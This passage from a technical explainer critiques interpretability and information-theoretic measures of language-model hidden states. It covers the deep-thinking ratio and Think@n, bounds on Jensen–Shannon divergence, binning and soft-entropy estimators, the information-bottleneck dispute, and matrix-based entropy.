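This result does not transfer directly to the original ratio. On any given text, the lasting rule places the settling depth at the same layer as the original rule or later, so it counts at least as many deep tokens. The two GPT-OSS-120B responses that Chen and colleagues print in full or in part have ratios of only 13.9% and 19.0%. A list dominated by punctuation also does not prove that punctuation settles late more often than other tokens, because punctuation is so common. Showing that would require the share of deep tokens within each token type.

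Hu (2026), in *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation*, also requires stability but defines it by the top-ranked token instead of JSD. A token settles at the first layer where the top-ranked token matches the last layer's and keeps matching it in every later layer. Across six models of 7 to 21 billion parameters, the share of tokens that settled in the top quarter of the network ranged from 33% for Llama-3.1-8B to 85% for gpt-oss-20B, and exceeded half in five of the models.

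The low figure for Llama may reflect the text it generated as well as its layers. It was the only model in the group without further training after pretraining, and one run of 2,048 tokens contained only 45 distinct tokens. Repetitive text is easy to predict, so the model's predictions may settle in earlier layers.

Hu's top-token rule can also detect a change between layers when the JSD is close to zero. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 at one layer and these values swap at the next, the top token changes, but the JSD is only 0.0003 bits. The rule misses some changes that produce a large JSD, such as when the top token stays the same while its probability rises from 0.1 to 0.99. The top-token rule suits questions about which token is most probable, while the JSD rule suits questions about the whole distribution. Shares of "late" tokens obtained with the two rules are not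 comparable.

### Does the ratio track accuracy?

Chen and colleagues tested eight model variants: GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B at low, medium and high reasoning settings, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on outputs of DeepSeek-R1, and Qwen3-30B-Thinking. The benchmarks were three sets of competition mathematics problems (AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025) and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Each model answered every question 25 times.

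For each model and benchmark, they sorted the responses by deep-thinking ratio, divided them into five equal groups and computed the Pearson correlation between ratio and accuracy across the groups. They did the same for measures of length and confidence. Self-certainty, the best of the confidence measures, is the average KL divergence from a uniform distribution to the model's output.

| Measure | Mean correlation with accuracy |
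|---|---|
| Deep-thinking ratio | 0.687 |
| Self-certainty | 0.605 |
| Negative entropy of the output | 0.571 |
| Log-probability of the text | 0.527 |
| Negative perplexity | 0.219 |
| Number of tokens | −0.594 |

The ratio had the highest mean, and its correlation was positive in 30 of the 32 combinations. Both exceptions were on AIME 2024, including one of −0.657 for Qwen3-30B-Thinking.

These correlations are weaker evidence than they appear. Each is calculated from five points, and only 12 of the 32 reach 0.878, the usual threshold for significance at the 5% level with that few points. Averaging within groups also removes most of the variation between responses. If the five groups had accuracies of 50%, 51%, 52%, 53% and 54%, the correlation could be 1 even though the ratio would be almost useless for judging a single response. The ratio's lead over self-certainty is 0.08, which is small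 compared with the variation in its correlation, from −0.657 to 0.976.

The grouping also appears to combine responses to different questions. If easy questions produce a higher ratio than hard ones, the ratio will correlate with accuracy even if it is no higher for correct answers than for incorrect answers to the same question. Length is another possible confounder. Of the two printed responses, the correct one had 3,725 tokens and a ratio of 19.0%, and the incorrect one had 27,724 tokens and a ratio of 13.9%.

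When Chen and colleagues raised the reasoning setting of GPT-OSS-120B, accuracy increased but the ratio fell on both benchmarks they plotted, which is hard to reconcile with the name "reasoning effort". They suggest that the model spreads its work over more tokens and so needs less depth for each, and they warn that the ratio may not be comparable between models or settings. Length alone does not lower an average, so the higher setting must reduce the share of deep tokens, for instance by adding many that settle early. The ratio may still help to rank responses under one setting, but it does not measure total effort.

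On GPQA-Diamond, with GPT-OSS-20B at its high setting, a threshold of g = 0.25 gave a flatter relation between the ratio and accuracy than 0.5 or 0.75. Varying ρ from 0.8 to 0.95 changed the size of the ratio but kept the relation positive. Under the paper's formula, a lower ρ admits more layers and so labels more tokens as deep, although Chen and colleagues call it stricter. Since GPQA-Diamond was also one of the four test benchmarks, thresholds chosen on it should be tested on new data.

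### Think@n

A better test is to choose between responses to the same question. A common way to improve a reasoning model is to sample many responses and take the most frequent answer. Chen and colleagues propose *Think@n*, which generates the first 50 tokens of each response and computes the deep-thinking ratio on them. It then finishes only the half with the highest ratios and votes among those. With 48 responses per question, this reduced the number of generated tokens by 48% to 50%. For GPT-OSS-120B on AIME 2025, the number of tokens per problem fell from 307,600 to 155,400.

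The table shows accuracy in percent for a vote among all 48 responses and for votes among half of them.

| Model and benchmark | All 48 | Shortest half | Highest self-certainty | Highest deep-thinking ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 92.7 | 87.3 | 87.3 | 94.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2024 | 92.7 | 88.0 | 91.3 | 93.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 80.0 | 77.3 | 78.0 | 80.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA-Diamond | 73.8 | 73.3 | 76.0 | 74.7 |
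| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2025 | 86.7 | 90.0 | 86.7 | 90.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2024 | 93.3 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 93.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, HMMT 2025 | 63.3 | 63.3 | 63.3 | 66.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, GPQA-Diamond | 67.8 | 68.2 | 68.2 | 69.7 |

Think@n was never worse than the full vote. It also matched or beat the shortest half in every row, so the ratio is probably more than a proxy for length. Length cannot directly affect the ranking here, because every ratio is computed from exactly 50 tokens.

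Finishing any half of the responses would save a similar amount of computation, so the saving doesn't depend on JSD. The natural way to test whether the ratio keeps accuracy from falling is to compare it with a vote among 24 responses picked at random, but the main results omit this comparison. The gains over the full vote are also small. GPT-OSS-120B gained 2.0 points on AIME 2025, where each of the 30 problems is worth 3.3 points. In a separate table for the same model and benchmark, the full vote scores 90.0% instead of 92.7%, a larger difference than the gain.

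It is also odd that the first 50 tokens are enough. On AIME 2025 they gave 94.7%, against 92.0% for the first 2,000 tokens and 94.0% for whole responses. The two printed responses open by restating the problem and setting up coordinates. At a ratio of 14% to 19%, a 50-token opening contains only seven to ten deep tokens. The ranking may capture something useful about how a response begins, but it can hardly measure the effort of solving the problem.

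### JSD against KL divergence and cosine similarity

Chen and colleagues also computed the ratio on GPT-OSS-120B, at its medium setting, with two other measures. One was the KL divergence from the last layer's distribution to each earlier layer's. The other was cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the hidden states and can be computed without a lens.

| Measure | Correlation on AIME 2025 | Correlation on HMMT 2025 |
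|---|---|---|
| JSD | 0.869 | 0.895 |
| Cosine distance | 0.633 | 0.172 |
| KL divergence | −0.698 | 0.409 |

They take this as a reason to prefer JSD, but they report applying the same configurations to all three measures, which appears to include the threshold of 0.5. The measures have different scales. If the last layer gives a token a probability of 1, JSD falls to 0.5 bits when an earlier layer gives that token a probability of 0.29, while KL divergence falls to 0.5 bits only at 0.71. For cosine distance, 0.5 means an angle of 60 degrees between two hidden states. KL divergence would class more tokens as deep in such cases, so its poor result could come from the threshold. A fair test would use thresholds that class the same share of tokens as deep for each measure, or report the correlation over a range of thresholds.

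Their suggested explanation for the KL result, that flat early predictions can make KL divergence artificially small, is also doubtful. In the direction they use, a flat early prediction makes the divergence large. With a vocabulary of 201,000 tokens, it would be 17.6 bits if the early prediction were uniform and the final prediction put all its probability on one token.

In *Sampling-Free Uncertainty Quantification via Hidden State Dynamics in Language Models*, Bu, Zou and colleagues found that KL divergence to the last layer fell with depth on average, but that the curves for individual tokens were highly irregular. They attributed this to the mismatch between the lens and the middle layers, so they used the cosine similarity between each hidden state and the last one instead. For each token, they located the layer where the similarity curve bent most sharply. One score measured how little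 the similarity varied up to that layer, and another measured its average slope afterwards.

These scores, combined over the tokens of a response, separated correct from incorrect answers better than methods that sample several responses. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the AUROC was 83.7% on Natural Questions and 71.4% on the GSM8K mathematics problems, where SAR, one of the sampling methods, reached 65.4%. Cosine similarity can therefore be useful despite its weak results in the deep-thinking comparison. Bu and colleagues did not test JSD in the same detector, so their results can't be used to rank the two measures.

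Cosine similarity compares whole hidden states, including parts that do not affect the next token, and ignores their length. The coordinates of hidden states often change sharply at the last layer, so a low similarity can reflect this change more than any change in the prediction. JSD compares only predictions, but depends on the lens. JSD measures more directly when a prediction settles, and cosine similarity is a useful check because it is unaffected by the lens's errors.

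### How entropy limits JSD

When JSD is written in terms of entropies, its first term is the entropy of the mixture. Over V outcomes this is at most log V, so

JSD(p, q) ≤ log V − ½(H(p) + H(q))

Two widely spread distributions therefore cannot have a large JSD. For example, p = (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1) and q = (0.1, 0.1, 0.4, 0.4) share none of their most likely outcomes. Each has an entropy of 1.72 bits, and their mixture is uniform, with an entropy of 2 bits. Their JSD is the difference, 0.28 bits, which is the maximum for two distributions over four outcomes with this average entropy.

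This limit matters only when it is below the general ceiling of 1 bit, which happens when the average entropy is within 1 bit of its maximum. Equivalently, the effective number of candidates must be more than half the number of outcomes. This is common with 16 outcomes, where it must be more than 8, but a vocabulary of 100,000 requires more than 50,000, or an average entropy above 15.6 bits. Lens distributions seldom come close to that, except perhaps in early layers, where they are almost flat.

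The limit does matter for mixture-of-experts models. These models replace the feed-forward part of a layer with many smaller networks, called experts. For each token, a router gives every expert a probability and sends the token to the few with the highest. In *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied four such models with 16 to 128 experts per layer. They ran the same sentences in English and 12 other languages, averaged the router's probabilities over each sentence, and measured the JSD between the averages for each translation and its English original.

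Routing entropy fell with depth, which raised the upper limit on JSD. Uncorrected JSD could therefore rise towards the output just because its limit did. Dividing each JSD by log E − ½(H(p) + H(q)), where E is the number of experts, corrects for this. The corrected divergence was high in the first and last layers and low in the middle, most clearly in Qwen3-30B-A3B. The first layers of Phi-3.5-MoE did not follow this pattern, and in OLMoE, a model trained mostly on English, it appeared clearly only for French and Chinese. Languages whose middle-layer routing was closer to English also had higher reading-comprehension scores.

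However, the correction can give a tiny difference the highest possible value when both distributions are almost uniform. This is because the divisor equals the JSD plus the KL divergence from the mixture to a uniform distribution, so the result is the share of the two distributions' unevenness that they do not have in common. For example, suppose one sentence gives eight of 16 experts a probability of 0.07 each and the other eight 0.055 each, and its translation swaps the two groups' probabilities. The JSD is 0.01 bits, but the corrected value is 1.

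The correction shrinks JSD values when distributions are concentrated. With 128 experts and an average entropy of 4 bits, the entropy limit used as the divisor is 3 bits, but JSD cannot exceed 1 bit, so the corrected value cannot exceed one third. The correction therefore tends to enlarge early values and shrink late ones. The last layers had high values despite this shrinking, while the high values in the first layers may be partly due to the enlargement. Dividing by the smaller of 1 bit and the entropy limit would avoid shrinking the late values, and plotting the uncorrected JSD alongside would show how much the early ones were enlarged. The correction is best left out for lens distributions over a large vocabulary, because the 1-bit ceiling is nearly always lower than the entropy limit.

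### Truncation and numerical floors

For a model with 24 layers and a vocabulary of 201,000, storing the complete lens distributions for one response of 2,048 tokens in 32-bit numbers takes about 40 gigabytes. Researchers therefore often keep only the most likely tokens. Hu saved the top 256 at each layer and rescaled their probabilities to sum to 1 before computing entropy.

Truncating a distribution to its top tokens and rescaling can remove most of the entropy. In the earlier example, one token has a probability of 0.9 and 50,000 others share the remaining 0.1, giving 2.03 bits. If we keep the top 256 tokens and rescale, the leading token's probability rises to 0.9994 and the entropy drops to 0.01 bits. Keeping 256 tokens also caps the entropy at 8 bits, so a flat distribution from an early layer appears far more concentrated than it is. The effect varies by layer because the top 256 tokens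 hold nearly all the probability in a concentrated distribution and very little in a flat one.

Comparing two layers is also difficult because their top tokens differ. Hu combined the two lists, assigned a probability of 10⁻⁹ to any token missing from one of them, and rescaled again before computing the KL divergence in nats. The result depends on the floor chosen for missing tokens. If one layer gives a probability of 1 to a token missing from the other layer's list, the divergence is about 20.7 nats with a floor of 10⁻⁹ and 27.6 nats with a floor of 10⁻¹². JSD would hardly change, because it is almost at its maximum with either floor. But truncation can still distort JSD, because a token that falls just outside one layer's list is treated as almost impossible in that layer.

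A safer method is to look up the exact probability of every listed token at both layers and combine all remaining tokens into a single "other" outcome. Merging outcomes can never increase JSD, so the result is a lower bound on the full value. Better still is to compute entropy and JSD from the complete distributions while the model runs and store only the results, a few numbers per token and layer.

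Adding a small constant to each probability to avoid taking the logarithm of zero can change the distribution. With 200,000 tokens, a constant of 10⁻⁶ raises the total probability by 0.2, while 10⁻¹² adds almost nothing. The 16-bit format common in model code also rounds probabilities below about 3 × 10⁻⁸ to zero, so it is better to convert the logits to 32-bit numbers before the softmax. Rounding can still make the JSD of two nearly identical distributions slightly negative, so the code should set negative values to zero before taking a square root.

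## Comparing inputs or models from samples of activations

JSD can also compare two sets of hidden states directly, without a lens. A researcher might ask at which layers the states for true statements differ from those for false ones, how the states for English sentences differ from those for their French translations, or how much fine-tuning changed the states for the same texts. The researcher saves the hidden state at one layer and one token position for every input in both groups, and treats the two sets as samples from two distributions. The researcher must then estimate the entropies and the JSD from a few hundred or a few thousand vectors, each with thousands of coordinates, so the choice of estimator can determine the result.

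### Why researchers sort the states into bins

Entropy has a continuous version, which replaces the sum over outcomes with an integral over a density. It is poorly suited to comparing layers because it depends on scale. Multiplying every state by a factor a adds log₂ a bits per coordinate, so a layer that only doubles each 4,096-dimensional state raises the continuous entropy by 4,096 bits. *Learning is Forgetting* gives this as a main reason for using discrete outcomes. Rescaling both groups doesn't change the JSD between two continuous distributions, because both densities change by the same factor. But computing the JSD requires the densities, and researchers have only samples.

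The solution that takes the least computation is to build one histogram per coordinate. In *Representations as Language*, Conklin and Smith (2024) divided each coordinate's observed range into equal-width bins, computed the entropy of each histogram and averaged the entropies over the coordinates. This method ignores dependence between coordinates, as they acknowledge.

Suppose the states in group A are (0, 0) and (1, 1), equally often, and those in group B are (0, 1) and (1, 0), equally often. In each coordinate, both groups are half zeros and half ones, so the average JSD per coordinate is 0. But the groups share no states, so their true JSD is 1 bit. If all the states are rotated by 45 degrees, the groups share no values in either coordinate, and the average JSD becomes 1 bit with three or more bins. Conklin and Smith describe their estimator as invariant to linear transformations, but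 that holds only for stretching or shifting individual coordinates.

A single extreme value can also spoil a histogram. If 999 values range from −1 to 1 and one is 99, ten equal bins are each 10 wide, so all 999 ordinary values fall into the first.

Binning whole vectors would capture the dependence between coordinates, but with 4,096 coordinates, even two bins per coordinate give 2^4096 cells. Almost every state would be the only one in its cell, so the JSD between any two samples would be close to 1 bit.

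### Soft binning

*Information Structure in Mappings* (Conklin, 2025) introduced the soft-entropy estimator that *Learning is Forgetting* later applied to large models. The estimator takes the cosine between each hidden state and K random points on a sphere, divides the cosines by a temperature ε, and applies a softmax to give the state a partial membership of each point. It then averages these memberships over the hidden states. To compare two groups of hidden states, the researcher uses the same points for both and computes the JSD between the two averages.

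The temperature ε acts as the bin width. Suppose the points in two dimensions are (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), and every state in group A points along (1, 0). The cosines are then 1, 0, −1 and 0. At ε = 1, the softmax gives 0.53, 0.20, 0.07 and 0.20, with an entropy of 1.68 bits out of a possible 2, even though the states are identical. If every state in group B points along (0, 1), the JSD between the groups is only 0.16 bits. At ε = 0.1, each group's entropy is about 0.001 bits and the JSD is almost 1 bit.

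High-dimensional states need a much lower temperature. The cosine between a state of 4,096 numbers and a random point is typically about 1/64, so at ε = 1 the softmax is almost flat whatever the states are. *Learning is Forgetting* therefore sets the temperature from the width d of the hidden state and the number of points:

ε ≈ 1 / √(2d ln K)

For d = 4,096 and K = 100, this is about 0.005. Conklin had used 50 points and a fixed scaling equivalent to ε = 0.01, so values from the two works are not directly comparable.

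Soft assignment cannot raise a JSD, for the same reason that merging outcomes cannot. Apart from sampling error, the JSD computed from soft assignments is therefore a lower bound on the true JSD. It also misses differences that are only in the lengths of the state vectors.

Conklin tested the estimator on samples from 1,000 random normal distributions with 16 to 256 dimensions, whose entropies have an exact formula. With 100 samples, it had lower error than per-coordinate histograms or k-means clustering, which groups nearby states and counts each cluster as an outcome. Overall, it was more accurate than histograms and slightly less accurate than clustering, especially in higher dimensions, but it required far less computation. Normal distributions are an easy case, as Conklin notes, and hidden states in current models have thousands of dimensions.

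### Conklin's four measures

Conklin and Smith used binned states to describe how a model organises its inputs. Each state carries a label, such as its token, its part of speech or the *bigram* (pair of neighbouring tokens) it belongs to. For a small example, suppose there are four bins and two equally common tokens. Half the "tea" states fall in bin 1 and half in bin 2, while half the "coffee" states fall in bin 2 and half in bin 3. With Y for the bin and K for the number of bins, the measures are:

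| Measure | Calculation | Value in the example | High when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | H(Y) / log K | 0.75 | States spread over all the bins |
| Variation | Average over labels of H(Y given the label) / log K | 0.50 | States with the same label differ |
| Regularity | Information minus variation | 0.25 | The label predicts the bin |
| Disentanglement | JSD between the labels' distributions | 0.50 | Labels occupy different bins |

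In the 2024 version, disentanglement is the JSD between the states for one label and the states for all other labels, averaged over labels. Conklin's 2025 version compares all labels at once, weights them by frequency and divides by the entropy of the labels, so that 1 means complete separation. Regularity and disentanglement then both measure how much information the label and the bin share, with different weights and divisors, so a rise in both is largely one finding.

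Conklin and Smith first applied the measures to small transformers that they trained to turn sentences into formal expressions or database queries. In the mid-sized model on the query task, the representations of different tokens moved apart in the first 1,000 steps, as accuracy on familiar kinds of sentence reached its maximum. Over a much longer second phase, the representations became more concentrated and those of different bigrams became more distinct. Runs with more disentangled bigrams tended to do better on unfamiliar combinations (r = 0.65), but there were only ten runs, and average accuracy on that test was 7.6%.

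Conklin found a similar order in larger language models. In five BERT models trained for 2 million steps, tokens became disentangled early, then overlapped more as bigrams and *trigrams* (runs of three tokens) separated. Among Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, larger models had more disentangled bigrams and trigrams.

Conklin also used 25 BERT models that differed only in their random starting weights to test whether these properties predict performance after fine-tuning. The share of information about bigrams and trigrams correlated with accuracy on QNLI, a test of whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, at 0.41. The share of information about single tokens correlated with accuracy at classifying sentiment at 0.25. That is a sensible pattern, since single words often reveal sentiment. However, the analysis counted five fine-tuned versions of each model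 as separate data points, and the published p-values match 125 independent models. With 25, a correlation must reach about 0.40 to be significant at the 5% level, so the first result barely passes and the second does not. (Averaging the five scores for each model first might strengthen both.)

### Estimators without fixed bins

Nearest-neighbour estimators infer density from the distance between each state and its nearest neighbours, with shorter distances implying higher density. The entropy estimate multiplies the logarithm of this distance by the number of dimensions, so the same relative error in distance causes a larger error in entropy when there are more dimensions. In 4,096 dimensions, overestimating every distance by 1% adds 59 bits to the estimate. Dorent and colleagues note that histogram, nearest-neighbour and kernel methods all scale poorly with dimension and sample size.

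A classifier trained to tell the groups apart gives a lower bound on their JSD without density estimation. As explained earlier, the bound is 1 bit minus the classifier's average log loss. If the loss is 0.3 bits on new examples, the JSD is at least 0.7 bits. The examples must be new because a linear classifier with 4,096 inputs can separate almost any 400 training points perfectly, even with random labels. A bound computed from its training loss could therefore be close to 1 bit even when both samples come from the same distribution. On held-out data from that distribution, the expected loss is at least 1 bit, so the expected bound is zero or below. A low bound can mean either that the groups are similar or that the classifier is poor.

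*Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* uses an autoencoder to learn its bins. A matrix maps each hidden state to a code with four times as many entries, a step function sets each entry to 0 or 1, and a second matrix reconstructs the state from the code. Training penalises reconstruction error, the entropy of the code, and correlations between its bits. The entropy estimate is the sum of the entropies of the individual bits. On synthetic vectors built from r independent coin flips, the method accurately estimated the entropy as r bits, while a version without the entropy and correlation penalties gave clearly higher values.

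In Llama 3.2-1B, the entropy at each layer rose with the number of preceding tokens and then levelled off, which took more tokens in deeper layers. The paper interprets this as a limit on how much context each layer can hold. Adding more worked examples of sentiment classification to the prompts lowered the entropy at the last token, even though it made the prompts longer. The examples may lead the model to discard information irrelevant to the task. Or the last token's state may become more similar across prompts as more of each prompt serves the same purpose.

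Summing single-bit entropies gives the correct total only if the bits are independent, and removing pairwise correlation does not guarantee this. If two bits are independent fair coin flips and a third is 1 exactly when they differ, no pair is correlated, but the sum is 3 bits and the true entropy is 2. The independence assumption matters because the reported values reach about 1,000 bits, while an estimate from counting distinct codes among 262,144 sentences cannot exceed 18 bits. The printed formula also omits one of the two terms in each bit's entropy. It gives 0.5 bits for a fair coin flip instead of 1, so the implementation presumably includes the missing term. The study trained a separate autoencoder for each layer and position, so their codes don't share a set of outcomes. Computing a JSD between two groups would require one autoencoder for both.

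### A JSD from nothing

Two samples from the same distribution almost never have identical histograms, so their estimated JSD is above zero. The size of this bias follows from a standard correction for entropy. With N independent draws over K bins, and N much larger than K, estimated entropy is too low by about (K − 1)/(2N) nats, because chance makes a sample look more uneven than its source. The mixture of two samples contains 2N draws, so its entropy is too low by half as much. In the JSD, these two errors partly cancel, leaving an excess of

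(K − 1)/(2N) − (K − 1)/(4N) = (K − 1)/(4N) nats

With 50 bins and 200 states per group, this is 0.06 nats (0.09 bits), even though both groups come from the same distribution. With 2,000 states per group, it is 0.009 bits.

The bias can also create a trend across layers. If the states occupy 10 bins at one layer and 50 at a later one, the expected JSD from 200 states per group rises from 0.016 to 0.09 bits. In a plot of these values, the groups would seem to separate with depth.

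Groups of unequal size cause a similar problem. For sample sizes N₁ and N₂, K bins and an equally weighted mixture, the bias is about (K − 1)(1/N₁ + 1/N₂)/8 nats. With 50 bins, it is 0.09 bits for two groups of 200, but 0.05 bits for groups of 200 and 2,000. A study comparing several languages with English should therefore use the same number of sentences for each language.

The Miller–Madow correction, which Conklin and Smith apply, adds (K − 1)/(2N) nats to each entropy. It removes most of the bias when samples are large but fails when bins outnumber states. For 2,000 bins and 200 states per group, the formula predicts a JSD bias of 2.5 nats, well above the maximum possible JSD of 0.69 nats.

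A permutation baseline works with any of these estimators. The researcher shuffles the group labels, recomputes the JSD, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times at every layer. With 50 equally likely bins and 200 states per group, the shuffled values average 0.09 bits, and 95% are below 0.12. An observed JSD of 0.10 bits would be unremarkable, but 0.15 would be evidence of a real difference, perhaps 0.06 bits after subtracting the shuffled average.

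States from the same text resemble one another, so each shuffle must give them all the same label. When the data are paired, as with translations or two checkpoints run on the same texts, the shuffle should swap labels within each pair. A classifier has to be retrained after every shuffle, so its baseline takes a lot of computation.

Conklin's measures have the same bias. When a label has few examples, its estimated entropy is too low, which inflates its regularity. Any trigram is rarer than the tokens it contains, so some of the apparent information about context may come from small samples. Comparisons between models on the same texts are safer, because the number of examples per label doesn't change.

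### The dispute over the information plane

A long argument about small networks depended on the width of the bins used to group neuron outputs. In *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) tracked during training the *mutual information* between a layer and the input, and between the layer and the correct answer. Mutual information here is how much knowing the layer's state reduces uncertainty about the input or the answer. A plot of one quantity against the other is called the *information plane*. Their network had 12 binary inputs, giving 4,096 possible patterns, and layers of 2 to 12 neurons. They divided each neuron's output, which ranged from −1 to 1, into 30 bins.

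Information about the answer rose quickly at first. Then, for most of training, information about the input fell. They called this second phase compression and believed it was largely why deep networks can avoid overfitting.

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, argued that the result came mainly from the neurons' activation function. The original network used tanh, which flattens out near −1 and 1. When Saxe and colleagues replaced it with ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs and has no upper limit, they found no compression. The original researchers replied publicly that their critics did not know how to estimate mutual information. Saxe and colleagues tried kernel and nearest-neighbour estimators and still found no compression. An updated version of their paper adds that networks do compress irrelevant parts of the input,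 but while fitting the data rather than in a later phase.

*Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) showed that the mutual information both sides were trying to estimate could not have changed during training, and that the measured changes came from binning the activations. A network without internal noise always gives the same state for the same input. With an activation function such as tanh, different inputs almost always give different states, so the exact state identifies the input. For 4,096 equally likely inputs, the mutual information is therefore log₂ 4,096 = 12 bits at every layer throughout training, and for continuous inputs it is infinite.

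Suppose a neuron's outputs for four inputs are −0.6, −0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 early in training, and −0.99, −0.95, 0.95 and 0.99 later, once its weights have grown. Because the network has no noise, the entropy of the binned outputs equals their mutual information with the input.

| Bins between −1 and 1 | Bits early in training | Bits later | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | No change |
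| 30 | 2 | 1 | Compression |
| 256 | 2 | 2 | No change |

Goldfeld and colleagues concluded that binned information measures clustering, or how close together the states for different inputs are. They confirmed this with networks that add random noise to each neuron, where mutual information is finite and can change. Mutual information fell when states of the same class moved closer together. But a regularised version of the network generalised better than the original despite showing almost no compression. This is evidence against compression as the cause of good generalisation. Even in these networks, accurate estimates took many samples, in one case 4 million for a network whose widest layer had 12 neurons.

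Later studies have not settled how common compression is. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) adjusted the bins to the observed activity and found compression in some networks with ReLU-like functions. *Information Bottleneck Theory on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) found no compression in standard image networks, even with tanh.

Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, trained networks whose neurons could take only 256 values, so that they could compute the information exactly instead of estimating it. On the original task, the output layer always showed compression, while the last hidden layer did so with tanh but not with ReLU. They also reran the ordinary networks with 30, 100 and 256 bins and got qualitatively different results for the same network. With ReLU and 30 bins, information about the answer appeared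 to increase from one layer to the next, which is impossible because each layer receives only the previous layer's output.

*Learning is Forgetting* applied the information plane to large language models, using soft entropy with 100 points. During the training of OLMo2 7B, an open model with published checkpoints, information about the following tokens rose first, and then information about the preceding tokens fell. The 1-billion-parameter version showed the same rise but not the fall. Across 47 open models, the ratio of the two kinds of information correlated with average benchmark performance at 0.52.

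Goldfeld and colleagues' objection applies less directly here because the labels are single tokens or short sequences. These occur in many contexts and produce many different states, so the information isn't automatically at its maximum. The values still describe clustering at only one resolution. Using 50 points instead of 100 preserved the two phases, but under the paper's formula this changes the temperature by only 8%, so it is weak evidence about other resolutions. Repeating an analysis at several quite different temperatures or bin widths is the best protection against another result like the one with 30 bins.

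### When every layer reaches the ceiling

In high dimensions, many small differences can together separate two groups almost completely. Suppose the coordinates are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the groups' means differ by 0.1 in every coordinate. With one coordinate, the best possible classifier is right 52% of the time, and the JSD is 0.002 bits. With 4,096 coordinates, the classifier is right 99.9% of the time, and the JSD is above 0.99 bits. Doubling the difference in means would hardly change this second JSD.

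A JSD close to 1 bit at every layer is therefore often correct, but it doesn't show where a model processes the difference. English and French sentences contain different tokens, so their states may be separable from the first layer to the last. The true JSD between the states at all positions taken together can't increase with depth, because each layer computes its output only from the previous layer's output. The JSD at a single position can increase, because attention brings in information from other tokens.

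Too many bins can produce the same flat curve without real separation. Goldfeld and colleagues trained an image network on handwritten digits and divided each neuron's output into only two bins, but the entropy of whole layers stayed near its maximum for 10,000 images, at every layer and throughout training. They had more success with individual neurons and pairs of images. In one layer, the entropies of most neurons fell during training, and distances between images of the same digit became distinct from distances between images of different digits.

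For language models, a researcher can project the states onto a few directions chosen with separate data and compute the JSD of the projected states. Raising the soft-entropy temperature also moves JSD values away from their maximum. Both methods measure how separable the groups are under a restriction, so the restriction must be the same at every layer. The distance between the group means divided by the spread within groups is also useful alongside JSD, because it keeps growing after JSD has levelled off.

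### Comparing states from different models

The coordinates of two separately trained models don't correspond, even if the models are equally wide. Like the rotation described earlier, swapping two coordinates throughout a model need not change its output. But if the original model's sampled states are at (1, 0), the altered copy's are at (0, 1), and the JSD between the samples is 1 bit. Soft binning doesn't help, because its random points are also fixed in one set of coordinates.

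A fine-tuned model starts from its base model's weights, and moderate fine-tuning usually leaves the two models' coordinates aligned well enough to compare. The transfer of a tuned lens from LLaMA 13B to Vicuna 13B, described earlier, supports this. Long retraining or a large gap between two checkpoints could weaken the alignment.

Even with aligned coordinates, a JSD between two samples ignores which state belongs to which input. If fine-tuning swapped the states of two prompts, the set of states would not change and the JSD would be zero, even though the model now represents both prompts differently. When both models process the same texts, researchers should also measure how far each text's state has moved.

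For separately trained models, it is safer to compute a measure within each model and then compare the results, such as the JSD between true and false statements in each model. Differences in width still affect the comparison. Conklin found that average entropy per layer rose with size across the Pythia models. After dividing the states into blocks of 32 coordinates to make models of different widths comparable, Conklin found that the largest models had more concentrated states, and that the 12-billion-parameter model's entropy per block was almost as low as the smallest model's. The blocks depend on the choice of coordinates, so a rotation that leaves a model's output unchanged could also change this result.

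## Measuring how many directions the hidden states fill

Entropy estimated from binned hidden states depends on the choice of bins. Matrix-based entropy needs no bins, because it measures how evenly a set of hidden states spreads over perpendicular directions. In many language models it falls sharply in the middle layers and recovers later, a pattern known as the *compression valley*. One extremely long vector, usually the first token's, can produce the valley by itself, although some researchers take the valley as a sign that middle layers discard irrelevant information.

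### From hidden states to an entropy

Matrix-based entropy is the Shannon entropy H of the shares p(i) = σᵢ² / Σⱼ σⱼ², where σ₁, σ₂, … are the singular values of a matrix Z. The rows of Z are the hidden states of one prompt's tokens at one layer.

Suppose a prompt has two tokens, with the states (3, 0) and (0, 1). The states are perpendicular, so the singular values are their lengths, 3 and 1. The squares are 9 and 1, the shares are 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy is 0.47 bits. If both states had the same length, the entropy would be 1 bit, the maximum for two tokens. The measure therefore depends on the states' lengths as well as their directions.

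The same shares can be computed from the *Gram matrix* ZZᵀ, which contains the dot product of every pair of tokens. Its eigenvalues are the squared singular values. *Layer by Layer* starts from this matrix and gives a more general formula, the Rényi entropy of order α:

S(α) = log(Σ p(i)^α) / (1 − α)

As α approaches 1, this becomes the Shannon entropy H, which that paper uses for most purposes. Higher orders give more weight to the largest shares, though the paper's appendix mistakenly states the opposite. At order 2, the two-token example gives −log₂(0.81 + 0.01) = 0.29 bits. Order 2 is popular because it can be computed without eigenvalues. The sum of the squared shares equals the sum of the squared entries of the Gram matrix, divided by the square of the sum of its diagonal entries.

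### Three meanings of effective rank

The rank of a matrix is the number of directions its rows fill, including those they barely use. *Effective rank* is a smoother count that gives little weight to those barely used directions. Papers define effective rank in at least three ways, and the results can differ by a factor of 100.

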